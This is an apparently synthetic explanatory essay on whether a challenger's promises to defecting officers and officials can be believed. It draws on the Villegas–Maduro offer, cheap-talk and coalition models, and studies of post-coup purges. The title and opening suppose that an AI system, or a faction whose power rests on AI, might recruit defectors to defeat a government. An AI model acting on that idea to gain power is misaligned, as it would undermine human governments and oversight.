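# Can Promises to Defecting Officers and Officials Be Believed? The Commitment Problem, and Whether an AI Could Solve It

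## What must an officer believe before changing sides?

Every government depends on soldiers, police, intelligence officers, pilots and ministry officials to carry out its orders. A challenger (whoever seeks to replace or defeat the government in office, the incumbent) will therefore often try to win some of them over. The challenger wants help now and promises protection and payment later, but once it has won, it may gain by breaking its word, and nobody will be left to stop it. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. It arises whether the incumbent is a dictator or an elected, constitutional government. It would also arise if the offer came from an AI system, or from a company or faction whose power rests on AI. The problem might be worse in that case, because such a challenger may have no physical presence and no record of keeping promises.

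### An offer to a pilot

In 2024 Edwin Lopez, a US Homeland Security agent at the embassy in the Dominican Republic, made an offer of this kind to Bitner Villegas, the air force officer who regularly flew Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Goodman (2025), in *‘Are you crazy?’ ‘A little…’*, reconstructed the episode from interviews with officials and the two men's text messages. Lopez proposed that Villegas secretly fly Maduro to a place where US authorities could arrest him. Villegas could choose the Dominican Republic, Puerto Rico or the US base at Guantanamo Bay. In return he would become very rich, and a hero to millions of Venezuelans.

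Villegas gave no answer but left his phone number. Lopez kept writing for 16 months, even after retiring from his government job in July 2025. In August he sent a link to the announcement that the US reward for Maduro's capture had risen to $50 million. In September, when Lopez pressed again, Villegas called him a coward and wrote that "the last thing we are is traitors". About two hours later Lopez wrote again, naming the pilot's three children, speaking of a better future for them in the United States and warning that time was running out. Villegas blocked the number.

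Villegas may simply have meant what he wrote about traitors. But an officer in his position who was tempted to change sides would have needed three assurances first.

He would have needed protection for himself and his family from a government that had jailed even powerful former allies it suspected of disloyalty. He would also have needed protection from the side he was joining. Hugo Carvajal, once Venezuela's military intelligence chief, broke with Maduro in 2019, backed the opposition leader Juan Guaidó and fled to Spain. In 2025 he pleaded guilty in a US federal court to drug trafficking and narcoterrorism charges, according to Antena 3's *Un spion din Venezuela*, a Romanian report that draws on CNN.

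Villegas would have needed to believe that he would get the reward. The $50 million was a public bounty for Maduro's capture, and the press release did not commit anyone to paying Villegas. The man who forwarded the release no longer worked for the government that would have had to pay.

He would also have needed to believe that the challenger would win, since a defector whose new side loses has to face the old one. According to Good Authority, a political science site, scholars who compared the armies of Algeria, Sudan and Venezuela in 2019 pointed to similar considerations: officers' material interests, offers of immunity for past abuses, and expectations about what other officers would do.

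Later events show how hard that last judgement is to make. The day after the final exchange of messages, Marshall Billingslea, a former US national security official, posted a photograph of Villegas at the hangar meeting, with Lopez cropped out. Nobody saw the pilot for days, until he appeared on the interior minister's television show, silent and with a raised fist. Just listening to an offer had put him in danger. Less than four months later, on 3 January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured Maduro. Runrun.es' *10 preguntas aún sin respuestas sobre la captura de Nicolás Maduro* gives the official counts of the dead, which include 47 Venezuelan soldiers and 32 Cubans who had guarded the president. Lopez's warning about time had been accurate, and some men died because they stayed loyal. But the interior and defence ministers were still in office two weeks after the raid, so other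 loyalists lost much less when Maduro fell.

### The forms of defection

A defector is an officer or official who leaves the side he serves to help its opponent. He need not join the opponent's forces. Neu (2021), a political scientist who studies armies during nonviolent uprisings, counts soldiers who follow orders inefficiently as well as those who disobey outright, demand that the ruler step down or join the opposition. Albrecht and Ohl (2016) write that soldiers ordered to suppress mass unrest can remain loyal and use force, exit by staying in barracks or going into exile, or resist by fighting for the challenger or starting a coup. An officer may also hand over a unit, information or, in Lopez's plan, the president.

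Coups are hard to classify because an officer who seizes power for himself is a challenger, while a colonel who brings his battalion over to the plotters is a defector. Neu objects that most research groups coups with other disloyalty, although they tend to end differently. In Sudan in April 2019, the army sided with protesters against Omar al-Bashir and then took power itself. In Benin in 1990, the army backed an opposition-led conference that sought to strip President Mathieu Kérékou of power, and the country went on to democratise. Neu analysed anti-authoritarian civil resistance campaigns from 1950 to 2011 and attributes the difference to how rulers had controlled their forces. A ruler who came in with the army's help and then built up a civilian party to replace it is more likely to face a coup. A ruler who hands out commands for personal loyalty and sets other security services to watch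 the army also causes resentment, but leaves the army too divided to take over, so its officers are more likely to defect.

How much an officer risks depends on how he defects. A commander who keeps his men in barracks can later blame confusion or bad communications, an excuse that isn't available to a pilot who lands the president at Guantanamo Bay. But an officer who defects by doing nothing will find it hard to prove afterwards that he meant to help the winning side.

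### Persuasion and credibility

Lopez's messages appealed to money, family, patriotism and urgency. Those appeals made the messages persuasive, but they are little evidence that the promise in them was credible. A promise is credible if the officer can expect the promiser to keep it after the officer has acted, either because keeping it will still serve the promiser or because breaking it will be impossible or harmful to the promiser.

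*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) makes this test precise. Cheap talk means messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. When such a message is about what the speaker intends to do, it can have two properties. It is *self-committing* if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has reason to carry it out. It is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Suppose two colleagues want to eat together, and one tells the other, "I'm off to Eatery 2." Her message is self-committing because once he believes her, she wants to be there. It is self-signaling because she gains nothing by misleading him.

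Their contrasting case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two partners choose how hard to work. If both work hard, each gets 7, and if both slack, each gets 6. If only one slacks, he gets 8 and the other gets 5. The statement "I will put in high effort; I expect you to do the same" fails both tests. The speaker wants her partner to work hard whatever she plans to do, and even if he believes her, she does better by slacking.

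A promise to reward a defector later resembles the partner's promise. Whether or not the challenger intends to pay, it wants the officer to believe that it will. Once he acts on that belief, the challenger has what it wanted, and paying him is a cost. Better wording cannot solve this problem, because a challenger who meant to cheat would use the same words.

Promises to act together are a little easier to believe. Farrell and Rabin discuss two hunters who each get 9 if both hunt a stag and 7 if both catch rabbits. If only one hunts the stag, she gets nothing and the other gets 8. "I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to join her does best to keep her word. It is not self-signaling, because she would want the other to hunt the stag even if she planned to catch rabbits herself. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the other hunter should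 ignore such a message, but Farrell and Rabin suspect that it would help considerably in practice. Plotters who tell a commander that they will move at dawn if he does are making this kind of promise. Their promise to pay him afterwards is harder to believe.

Farrell and Rabin add that real people seem to lie less, and to question one another less, than game theory suggests. An officer may therefore trust a promise the challenger has no incentive to keep, or doubt one the challenger has good reason to keep.

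In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, the political scientist Robert Powell distinguishes commitment problems from informational ones. In a commitment problem, parties may be unable to bind themselves to follow through on an agreement and may also have incentives to renege. In an informational problem, one side lacks knowledge of the other's strength or aims. An officer who doubts that the challenger will win has largely an informational problem, and news from the capital may settle it. An officer who doubts that the challenger will keep its promises may have all the relevant information. He may even know that its leaders sincerely intend to keep them, and still expect them to change their minds once they no longer need him. Powell says commitment problems arise where there is no effective monopoly on force. A change of regime is one such setting, because the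 people who cheat a defector will also control the courts he might turn to.

### A rule for the decision

A short calculation combines the three assurances. Let *p* be the officer's estimate of the chance that the challenger wins, and *k* his estimate of the chance that it keeps its word if it wins. The table gives an illustrative value for each of the five possible outcomes.

| | Challenger wins | Challenger loses |
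|---|---|---|
| **Officer switches** | R = 100 if the challenger keeps its word; B = −50 if it cheats him | F = −200 |
| **Officer stays loyal** | D = −60 | L = 40 |

Switching pays if

p[kR + (1 − k)B] + (1 − p)F > pD + (1 − p)L

The left side is what he can expect from switching, and the right side is what he can expect from staying. With the values in the table, switching leaves him better off by 150k + 10 if the challenger wins and worse off by 240 if it loses. He should therefore switch only if *p* is above 240/(150k + 250).

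The numbers are invented to show how the parts interact. They describe an officer for whom a failed defection would be catastrophic and staying loyal to the winning side would be modestly good. To switch, he must put the challenger's chance of winning above 0.60 if he trusts it completely (k = 1), above 0.74 if he thinks it as likely to cheat as to keep its promise (k = 0.5), and above 0.96 if he is sure it will cheat (k = 0). Switching can be the better choice in that last case only because a cheated defector, at −50, fares slightly better here than a loyalist of the defeated side, at −60. If the cheated defector fared worse than the loyalist, an officer who was sure of being cheated would stay loyal even if he were certain the challenger would win.

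Suppose k stays at 0.5 and the challenger improves its offer. Doubling the reward to 200 lowers the bar from 0.74 to 0.64. Providing a safe way out instead, which cuts the loss from failed defection from −200 to −50, lowers it to 0.51. To match that with money alone, the challenger would have to raise the reward to about 383, nearly four times the original sum. Protection matters more than money in this example because the officer discounts every extra dollar by his doubt that he will receive it, whereas an escape route already in place works whether or not the challenger is honest. Different values could change the order. For example, protection helps less where failed defectors face only a mild penalty.

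An officer's choice also depends on how he expects the winner to treat loyalists. At the start of the war with Iran in 2026, President Trump offered amnesty, a promise not to prosecute past acts, to Iranian officers and police who changed sides. Days later he warned that those who did not seek immunity now would face punishment. Such a threat lowers D. In the example, with k at 0.5, lowering D from −60 to −150 reduces the odds an officer needs to 0.58, while an officer who expects the winner to leave loyalists alone (D = 0) needs odds above 0.91. But *The Dangers of Defecting*, from Iran War Dispatches, reported that no clear plan for those who wished to leave followed the two statements. The statements did nothing about F, the term that weighs most in the worked example.

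In *Why some (but not all) Middle East militaries stand by their leaders* (The Washington Post, 2016), Albrecht summarised research based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and witnesses from Bahrain, Yemen and Syria. The findings broadly fit the rule. When an uprising begins, senior commanders mostly stay loyal because they prefer the limited but certain rewards of their position to a gamble. Their subordinates obey where superiors can watch and punish them. Bahrain is small and monitored its soldiers closely, and almost all military personnel there obeyed orders in 2011. In Syria the top officers stayed with Bashar al-Assad, but many lower-ranking soldiers left once their commanders' control weakened. In Yemen General Ali Mohsen held back in the uncertain first days of the protests. He turned against President Ali Abdullah Saleh only later, after reflecting on his marginal position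 and the likelihood that the president's son would soon inherit power. In the rule's terms, L had fallen, because Mohsen could expect little from the incumbent even if the incumbent survived.

The calculation assumes that an officer makes one choice on one day, but he can also wait, as Mohsen did, or stay in his barracks. It treats *p* as outside his control, though a pilot with the president on board might decide the outcome himself. It also assumes that the incumbent will deliver the rewards he promises. Zerba's dissertation on authoritarian rulers and their armies distinguishes the rights that an army negotiates from the credible guarantee of those rights. An officer who doubts the incumbent's promises should discount L much as he discounts R.

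### Officers who act for other reasons

Many officers do not decide mainly, or at all, on the basis of personal gain. Some will not fire on civilians. Good Authority reports that most observers believe Tunisia's army would have refused to shoot during the 2011 uprising, though close accounts suggest that President Ben Ali never asked it to. Other officers follow their unit. Mohsen's men went with him, but he also paid their salaries directly, so they had both loyalty and self-interest as reasons to follow.

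Concern for family can lead an officer to stay or to defect. General Iván Hernández headed both Maduro's presidential guard and military counterintelligence when a plan to bring the military over to the opposition failed in 2019. According to sources cited in Associated Press' *Clues to failed Venezuelan military uprising*, the Trump administration had refused visas he needed for his three-year-old son to have brain surgery in Boston. Those visas might have meant more to him than any sum of money.

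Researchers disagree about how much resentment matters. Dworschak, in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, cites work in which governments that split their forces into parallel units create grievances among soldiers and so raise the risk of defection, though he argues that the effect depends heavily on why the government split them. Gallopin, whose research appears in the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice*, thinks soldiers want to preserve themselves and watch one another for signals during the uprising itself. He considers it a mistake to read defections mainly as symptoms of widespread, long-standing grievances. Both can be right if grievances make soldiers willing to defect but their expectations determine when they do, since armies can stay resentful for years without defecting.

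Conviction enters the rule by lowering the value of staying. With k still at 0.5, an officer who wants no reward (R = 0) and has no moral motive would need a chance of victory above 0.87 to change sides. If serving the incumbent has become so repugnant to him that it takes 100 off both D and L, the threshold falls to 0.51. Principle has then replaced the payment, but he still needs a better than even chance of victory as long as failure means a loss of 200. If he also has the safe way out, he does better by leaving whatever the odds.

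Reza Azadikhah turned against the Iranian government although no challenger had offered him anything. He had worked for it for some twenty years, at first for what he took to be easy money, and came to understand that his reports on factories and their managers were going to Iranian intelligence. He deliberately failed his training and joined street protests. In 2016 a friend high in the government telephoned at one in the morning to say that the authorities would arrest Azadikhah the next day. He took his passport, called a taxi and left without packing. The friend, who had helped many others get out, stayed because he thought leaving was too dangerous for him. Azadikhah reached Armenia, where he worried constantly about spies. Another Iranian exile, the former intelligence operative Masoud Molavi Vardanjani, died in a shooting in Turkey that the Iranian government allegedly arranged.

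## Why might a winner break its promises to those who helped it?

An officer weighing an offer has to estimate k, the chance that the challenger will keep its word once it has won. Economists and political scientists who have modelled the problem focus on the winner's position after victory rather than the leader's character. They consider what the winner would give up by keeping its promise, what it would gain by breaking it, and who could punish it for doing so. They have found several distinct reasons to renege, and an officer who guards against one may still be cheated for another.

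### Cheating supporters one at a time

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, describes an island whose ruler collects a steady revenue. Challengers arrive at random and fight the ruler for the island. Both sides rely on supporters, whom Myerson calls captains because each brings a unit into battle, and the side with more captains is more likely to win. But between battles the ruler does not need them. People obey a recognised ruler because they expect everyone else to, so he collects the revenue whether or not he pays the captains who won him the island.

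In Myerson's numerical example the revenue is 90 a year. A challenger appears every five years on average (a rate λ of 0.2 a year), and future income loses value at a rate δ of 0.05 a year. Fighting costs each captain c = 5 in effort and danger. A side with n captains beats a side with m captains with probability

p = n^s / (n^s + m^s)

where s, set at 1.5, measures how much numbers count. A side with twice as many captains wins about 74% of the time.

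A captain bears his cost before the battle and collects his wage only if his side wins. An income of y a year that lasts until the next challenge is worth y/(δ + λ) to him today. At the lowest wage he would accept, the next battle will again be only just worth fighting, so it adds nothing to the sum. He will therefore fight if p × y/(δ + λ) is at least c, which means a wage of at least

y = c(δ + λ)/p

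If the armies are evenly matched, the minimum is 2.5 a year. That income is worth 10 to a captain whose side wins, so it is worth 5 to a captain with an even chance of winning, which just covers his cost.

All this assumes that the captain believes the promise. Suppose a leader has just beaten 30 captains with 30 of his own, and their wages take 75 of his yearly income of 90. If he pays them and keeps them for the next battle, his position is worth about 100 to him. If he cheats them all, it is worth 360, because he keeps the full 90 a year until the next challenger arrives and he has no captains to defend him. Whether he pays depends on what the captains can do to him if he doesn't.

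| Kind of leader | What happens when he cheats one captain | Largest rival force against which he can recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Only that captain deserts him | About 12 captains |
| With a weak court | All his captains refuse to fight the next battle | About 16 |
| With a strong court | His captains bring him down at once | About 38 |

An absolute leader deals with each captain separately, so he can secretly dismiss some of them. The captains who remain do not know that the army has shrunk, and they keep accepting the old wage for battles they are now more likely to lose. Captains who foresee this will not join him unless his rivals are so weak that he has good reason to keep a small force.

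A court is a place where the captains meet and learn how the leader treats each of them. Myerson calls it weak if all they can do about a leader who cheats them is stay home when the next challenger comes. That threat is enough when rivals are weak. Against rivals with 10 captains, a leader with 20 gains about 549 by paying them and 360 by cheating. Against rivals with 30 captains, the most he can gain by paying is 108.6, so he would cheat, and nobody will serve him. In a strong court, the captains can depose him immediately, so cheating gains him nothing and he prefers the 100 he gets by paying. When leaders with strong courts compete, they end up with 30 captains each, whose wages take 83% of the revenue. Leaders without a strong court cannot recruit anyone against such rivals. A leader who wants power therefore does better if he first gives his supporters the means to overthrow him.

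Captains have little reason to bring false complaints. A captain in good standing has a future income worth 10 and would lose it if the leader fell, so he complains only when the leader has already taken that income from him.

Officers who secretly agree to change sides resemble the captains of an absolute leader. The incumbent would arrest them if they met, so each may know only the man who contacted him. If a challenger has promised three colonels the same ministry, none of them can find out. The secrecy that protects them from the incumbent also removes the main check on the challenger. Myerson suggests that even a clandestine organisation like al-Qaeda may depend on a secure base where activists can gather with their leaders. A leader who cannot hold court, and has no regular system for paying and auditing his people, cannot build the trust they need to make sacrifices in his service.

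A court does not protect everyone, either. If the courtiers regard a man as an alien, the leader can cheat him without losing their confidence, and veterans of a long struggle may well see a latecomer from the enemy's army that way. The courtiers may also prefer a smaller group. In a version of Myerson's model where the captains share the revenue equally, they would choose a group of 22 against rivals of 30, because every newcomer takes a full share from them. A single leader would choose 30.

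The example also shows that k and p, the chance of winning, depend closely on each other. Against rivals with 30 captains, a force of fewer than about 6 has so little chance of winning that the wages needed to attract even those few would exceed the whole revenue. It is therefore irrational to join a force that one expects to stay that small, even if the leader could commit to giving all the revenue away. With the same leader and the same terms, it can be rational for everybody to join or for nobody to, depending on what officers expect each other to do. Even a perfectly honest challenger can fail because each officer expects the others to stay away.

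### Losing one's place in the new ruler's circle

Myerson's ruler cheats to keep money he owes. A winner may also pay its helpers once, as agreed, and then replace them with people it prefers. This possibility is central to selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) set out in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the coalition its central committee.

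A challenger has to draw away enough of the ruler's coalition to bring him down. He can offer those people a share of everything the treasury will yield in his first period of rule, but he cannot credibly promise them a place in later periods. The theory supposes that each person has some affinity with each leader, through friendship or shared ideas for instance, and that nobody knows how well he will suit the challenger until the challenger is in office. The new ruler then rebuilds his coalition from those who suit him best, since they are the hardest for the next rival to tempt away. The person whose defection tipped the balance has no better claim to a place than anyone else, and his chance of keeping one is W/S. The defector cannot commit himself to the new ruler either, because he may find that he dislikes him and listen to the next offer.

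In an example with invented numbers, a ruler has a revenue of 100 a year and hands out only private benefits such as salaries and contracts. He needs 10 generals from a pool of 100 qualified officers, each of whom values a payment next year at 90% of the same payment now. A challenger offers his own coalition of 10 the entire first year's revenue, or 10 each. Under the theory's formula, the ruler can keep his generals loyal by paying each of them 1.1 a year. A loyal general expects that salary indefinitely, which is worth about 11 today. A defector gets 10 at once and then has a one-in-ten chance of being kept on at 1.1 a year, which adds about 1. He therefore gains nothing by defecting, even though the immediate payment is about nine times his salary.

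If the challenger could guarantee the general a lasting place, the ruler would have to spend all 100 to keep his coalition. He spends only 11 because the challenger cannot make that promise believable.

The general in this example at least receives his first 10. *Institutions, Incentives, and Power*, a set of lecture slides on the theory, treats even that payment as uncertain, because the challenger chooses his coalition only after he has won. A promised 10 is then worth 1 to an officer with a one-in-ten chance of getting it. This version fits a defector whose reward comes after victory, while the 2002 article fits one who gets a large sum during the change of power and hopes for a career afterwards.

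How much a supporter loses when a ruler drops him depends on how many supporters the ruler needs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues imagine a leader with $1,000 who could spend it on a public good worth $20 to every citizen. If he has 10 supporters, he can instead give each of them $100, which they will prefer. If he has 100, he can give each only $10, so he does better to provide the public good. Supporters dropped by a ruler who needs few people therefore lose nearly everything, while those dropped by a ruler who needs many still share in much of what he provides. An officer who helps bring in a government that must satisfy millions of voters thus has less to lose if it later drops him, provided that it does not prosecute him.

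An incumbent ruler can keep patient officers for less money. If the generals in the invented case valued next year's payment at only half of this year's, the ruler would have to spend about 53 to keep them, instead of 11. Immediate cash should appeal most to officers who need it soon or who doubt that their present careers will last.

W/S is a simplification. An officer who has known the challenger for years may already know roughly where he will stand. One who rose in the incumbent's inner circle may have a worse-than-average chance, because the challenger's companions have had longer to prove that they suit him.

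Statistical support for the theory is weaker than it first appeared. *The Logic of Political Survival*, a 2003 book by the theory's creators, reported that coalition size explained differences between countries even after controlling for democracy. But coalition size and democracy tend to go together, and the book controlled only for the part of its democracy measure that coalition and selectorate size could not predict. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that this method attributed any shared effect to coalition size, exactly as if the regressions had left democracy out. When they controlled for democracy itself, 33 of the 70 published coefficients lost statistical significance or reversed their sign. The estimate for government spending, which the theory expects to rise with coalition size, went from 2.32 to −4.47.

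Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who developed the theory, replied the same year in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the criticism of their method but denied that coalition size had lost its predictive power, and they presented new tests. The disputed regressions concern matters such as public spending, growth, health and corruption, not what happened to people who changed sides, so correcting them neither confirms nor refutes the prediction about defectors.

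### Allies who grow strong enough to remove one another

A winner may also get rid of a helper simply because it can. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). Each player in their model has a fixed amount of power, which one can picture as troops, and players cannot make binding agreements. Under the simplest rule, any group with more than half of the total power can expel everyone else, who then lose their power for good. Every player wants above all to belong to the group that finally rules, and then to have as large a share of that group's power as possible.

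Under these rules, an alliance of two cannot last unless the partners are exactly equal. Otherwise the stronger has more than half of their combined power and will expel the weaker. Such an alliance is not self-enforcing, meaning that it would need an outsider to hold it together.

With three players of powers 3, 4 and 5, the result changes. The total is 12, so no player can act alone, but any two can expel the third. If 4 and 5 expelled 3, then 5 would outweigh 4 and expel him next. Player 4 can foresee this, so he refuses to take part. Player 3 refuses to join either 4 or 5 for the same reason. The alliance of all three therefore holds, even if they are neither honest nor fond of each other.

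Now suppose there is a fourth player with power 10. Anyone who allies with him is in danger, because he is stronger than any two of the others combined (7, 8 or 9). But the players with powers 3, 4 and 5 have a combined power of 12, which is enough to expel him. They do so because they know that their own alliance will hold once he has gone.

The model suggests that a defecting officer is in a poor position if he is the sole ally of a much stronger challenger, whatever he has been promised. He is safer among several allies who would each be in danger if he fell. Handing over his forces can destroy that safety. If player 3 puts his troops under player 5's command, player 5 has a strength of 8 against player 4's 4, and no longer needs either of them. Bringing a very large force does not guarantee the officer's safety either, since the others may unite against him.

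The model assumes that everyone knows everyone's strength, that a winner can expel an ally without loss, and that the expelled never return. Real winners are often unsure who would fight back, and some exiles return with an army. Such doubts can make a winner more careful with its allies than it would be in the model, or lead it to attack early an ally whose strength it has overestimated.

### Whom new rulers purge

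In *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, Goldring and Matthews (2023) studied what happened to people who had helped a ruler take power by force. They traced 289 members of 32 ruling bodies, such as juntas and politburos, that governed dictatorships between 1948 and 2000. Each dictatorship had begun with a regime-change coup, which replaces the whole ruling group and not only its leader. The researchers identified the key plotters and recorded whom the first ruler later purged. They counted a member as purged if the ruler expelled him from the body and stripped him of every other powerful post.

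They expected key plotters to be in special danger because people who have betrayed one ruler have shown that they might betray another. The new ruler gained from their willingness to overthrow a ruler, but it now threatens him.

The strength of the signal depends on why an officer changed sides. Suppose, in another invented example, that one officer in five is an opportunist who would desert any ruler for a good enough offer, and that half of the opportunists accept this one. If only a tenth of the other officers accept, opportunists make up 56% of the defectors, and the winner has good reason to trust a defector less than an average officer. But if the incumbent has ordered the army to fire on crowds, and half of the other officers leave as well, opportunists are still one in five of the defectors, so changing sides reveals nothing about whether an officer is an opportunist. A large private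 reward may attract the people whom the winner will least want to keep.

The raw counts support the prediction for men with guns and not for civilians.

| | Key plotters purged | Others purged |
|---|---|---|
| Military and security figures | 14 of 82 (17%) | 4 of 114 (3.5%) |
| Civilians | 1 of 9 (11%) | 12 of 84 (14%) |

Goldring and Matthews estimate that a military plotter's risk of being purged is about 6.4% a year, compared with 0.5% for other military figures, after adjusting for factors such as length of service, the ruler's time in office, and differences between rulers and years. The difference between the two estimates is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the regression term for the extra risk of being a military plotter is significant only at the 10% level.

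The researchers had expected civilian plotters to be purged most often, since a ruler could make himself safer by removing them without losing armed support. They found only nine such plotters, five of them from the 1948 communist takeover of Czechoslovakia, which is too few to settle the question. But rulers purged civilians who had not plotted four times as often as military figures who had not plotted. A ministry official who changes sides may therefore be in danger more because he commands no troops than because he is known as a traitor.

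Several features of the study limit what we can learn from it about promises. The researchers chose the 32 bodies for variety and availability of sources, not at random, and the main comparison uses 18 purges. "Not purged" includes people who died in office, were demoted or fell with the ruler. Some of the bodies lasted only days, so their leaders had little time to turn on anyone. The data also include only people who had a seat in the ruling body, which leaves out any helper whom the winner cheated on the first day.

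The figures also don't show whether rulers remove key plotters because plotting signals disloyalty. The researchers offer another explanation, which is that key plotters have the strongest claim to share power and the best chance to fill a ministry or a branch of the forces with their own followers. A ruler who wanted to govern alone would remove them even if he thought them perfectly loyal. But Goldring and Matthews cite work by Bokobza and colleagues, which found that dictators tended to keep ministers with a record of loyalty after failed coups. Rulers may therefore trust those who helped them keep office more than those who helped them take it.

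*Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) argues that rulers purge dangerous officers when those officers are temporarily weak, because trying to remove them may otherwise provoke the coup the ruler fears. If the officers' chance of a successful coup is 10% today but they expect it to recover to 40% later, the ruler can dismiss enough of them to bring the later figure down to 10%. They will put up with this because a coup today would give them no better odds. If their chances were already 40%, the same dismissals would set off a coup.

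Sudduth argues that officers are weak in this sense just after a successful coup. The coup has shown that enough armed men support the new ruler, so anyone who plots against him will struggle to find partners. As the months pass, people become less sure whom others support.

To test the idea, Sudduth used news reports and histories to record purges of military and security elites under 438 rulers in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. In a ruler's first year, the odds of a purge were about three times as high for those who had come to power by coup as for others. The gap narrowed with time and was no longer statistically significant after about six years. Rulers who had come to power by coup were also less likely than others to lose office to a coup during their first years, as the theory requires.

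Some of those purges might have removed only officers linked to the previous leader or government. Sudduth therefore repeated the analysis without officers whom the ruler dismissed for those links, and the first-year odds were still about 2.4 times as high. This is an indirect measure of how rulers treat their own helpers, since the remaining cases can include rivals who played no part in the coup. Sometimes the victims clearly did take part. Gaafar Nimeiry of Sudan, for example, took power in 1969 and within months dismissed three of the officers who had put him there.

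Sudduth disputes explanations that rest on secrecy, including Myerson's, because rulers often purge openly. Kim Jong-un, for example, dismissed his uncle in front of a party meeting. An officer therefore has less reason to feel protected by a court. Myerson's captains are safe if they learn of a betrayal and can act on it together, but in the months after a coup, when most promises to defectors fall due, they may all know of a betrayal and still be unable to act.

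A new ruler may break its promises to those who helped it without suspecting any of them of disloyalty. Dictators often give loyalists posts that require competence. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on non-democratic regimes, explains this as part of a dictator's effort to survive threats that include palace coups. An officer who has just helped to bring down a government has shown that he can do what such a ruler fears most.

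### Why many winners pay

Even in this dangerous setting, the rulers studied by Goldring and Matthews did not purge 68 of the 82 military plotters. Some of the 68 will have died, lost rank or fallen with their leader, but betrayal does not appear to be automatic. Myerson argues that rulers keep their promises because they expect to need supporters again. He takes this idea from Xenophon, a Greek writer who attributed the rise of the Persian king Cyrus the Great to his reputation for rewarding his captains generously after victory.

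In the model, a leader with a weak court can credibly promise his captains at most a fraction p × λ/(δ + λ) of the revenue. If he expects evenly matched battles every five years, he can promise up to 40%. If he expects one a century, the limit is about 8%, and if he expects none, it is zero. A strong court can still hold him to his promises in peacetime, because its threat to him does not depend on an outside enemy.

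Ivan the Terrible and Stalin turned on their courtiers. Myerson treats such tyrants as exceptions, made possible because their early supporters misjudged them. He finds the secure privileges of the Soviet party elite after Stalin's death closer to the normal pattern. This is a reasonable claim about regimes, but it offers less reassurance to an individual officer, who must decide before he can know which kind of ruler he is helping.

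A winner's expectation of needing help again also protects some helpers better than others. A captain can fight again, so his leader loses something by cheating him. Bitner Villegas, the pilot a US agent asked to deliver Nicolás Maduro, would have had nothing comparable left to offer once Maduro was in American hands. The United States would still have had a reason to pay him if other officers it hoped to win over were watching and believed they would be treated the same way.

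## How does an officer judge who will win?

An officer's estimate of *p*, the challenger's chance of winning, depends largely on what he thinks other officers will do. A challenger will probably win with most of the army behind it and lose with only a single company, so each commander wants to know what the others will do before he moves. He can't safely ask them, because the incumbent arrests people who ask. Even a strong and honest challenger can therefore fall short of the minimum force that Myerson's model requires.

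### Coups as coordination

On 15 May 1979 Jerry Rawlings, a flight lieutenant in Ghana's air force, attempted a mutiny and failed. His friend Boakye Djan, who commanded a company in the Fifth Battalion, had warned him that it would fail. In EAUMF's page *May 15, 1979*, Djan recalls that troops from the battalion went after Rawlings. If Djan had been there, his company would have had to arrest Rawlings, even though Djan had been best man at his wedding.

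On 4 June an air force corporal freed Rawlings from detention and took him to Broadcasting House, where he called on the junior ranks to mutiny. According to Africa Confidential, the head of the army, General Neville Odartey-Wellington, later shot his way into the building and announced that the coup had failed, but then appealed to Rawlings to come for talks. An officer listening to the radio that day would have heard both sides claim the upper hand, then one side offer to negotiate. The general died in the fighting, and the government fell.

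In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers in a coup join the side they think other officers will join. He treats coups as coordination games, or "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what ..." (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). On this view, a coup differs from a battle, which the stronger side wins, and from an election, which the more popular side wins. Singh studied seven Ghanaian coup attempts from 1967 to 1981 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000.

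Plotters therefore try to make their success look already settled. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Sutton's (2016) review of his book, *Seizing Power*. The plotters seize the main broadcasting station and announce that they have won and that the army is with them. If enough commanders believe the announcement, they stop resisting and it becomes true.

Such an announcement is close to cheap talk. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh says a general can make it more believable by showing his face on television. He will be punished severely if the coup fails, so viewers infer that he expects it to succeed. The Turkish plotters of 2016 had a newscaster read an anonymous statement, and Singh thinks it lacked credibility because no general showed his face.

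The Ghanaian interviews support Singh's account of officers' motives. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They leaned towards the likely winner out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers. They did not want to sacrifice their men to a lost cause or fire on fellow soldiers, which helps explain why most coups involve little bloodshed. However, the officers were recalling past decisions, and those who backed a disgraced junta may prefer to remember their choice as prudent rather than political.

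The Soviet coup of August 1991 is a harder test because an officer who judged by military strength would have picked the losing side. Senior officials moved against Mikhail Gorbachev with the military leadership's support. Singh argues that Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, and his allies persuaded the army and the public that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey. They called off the attack on the parliament building at the last moment, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

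### Ten commanders

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out how such decisions add up. He defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the person's expected benefits from acting begin to exceed the expected costs, so the threshold depends on fears and circumstances as well as opinions.

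Suppose an army has ten commanders. The first will switch sides even if nobody else has, the second will switch once one other has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. When the first commander switches, the second follows. Two have now switched, so the third does too, and eventually all ten defect.

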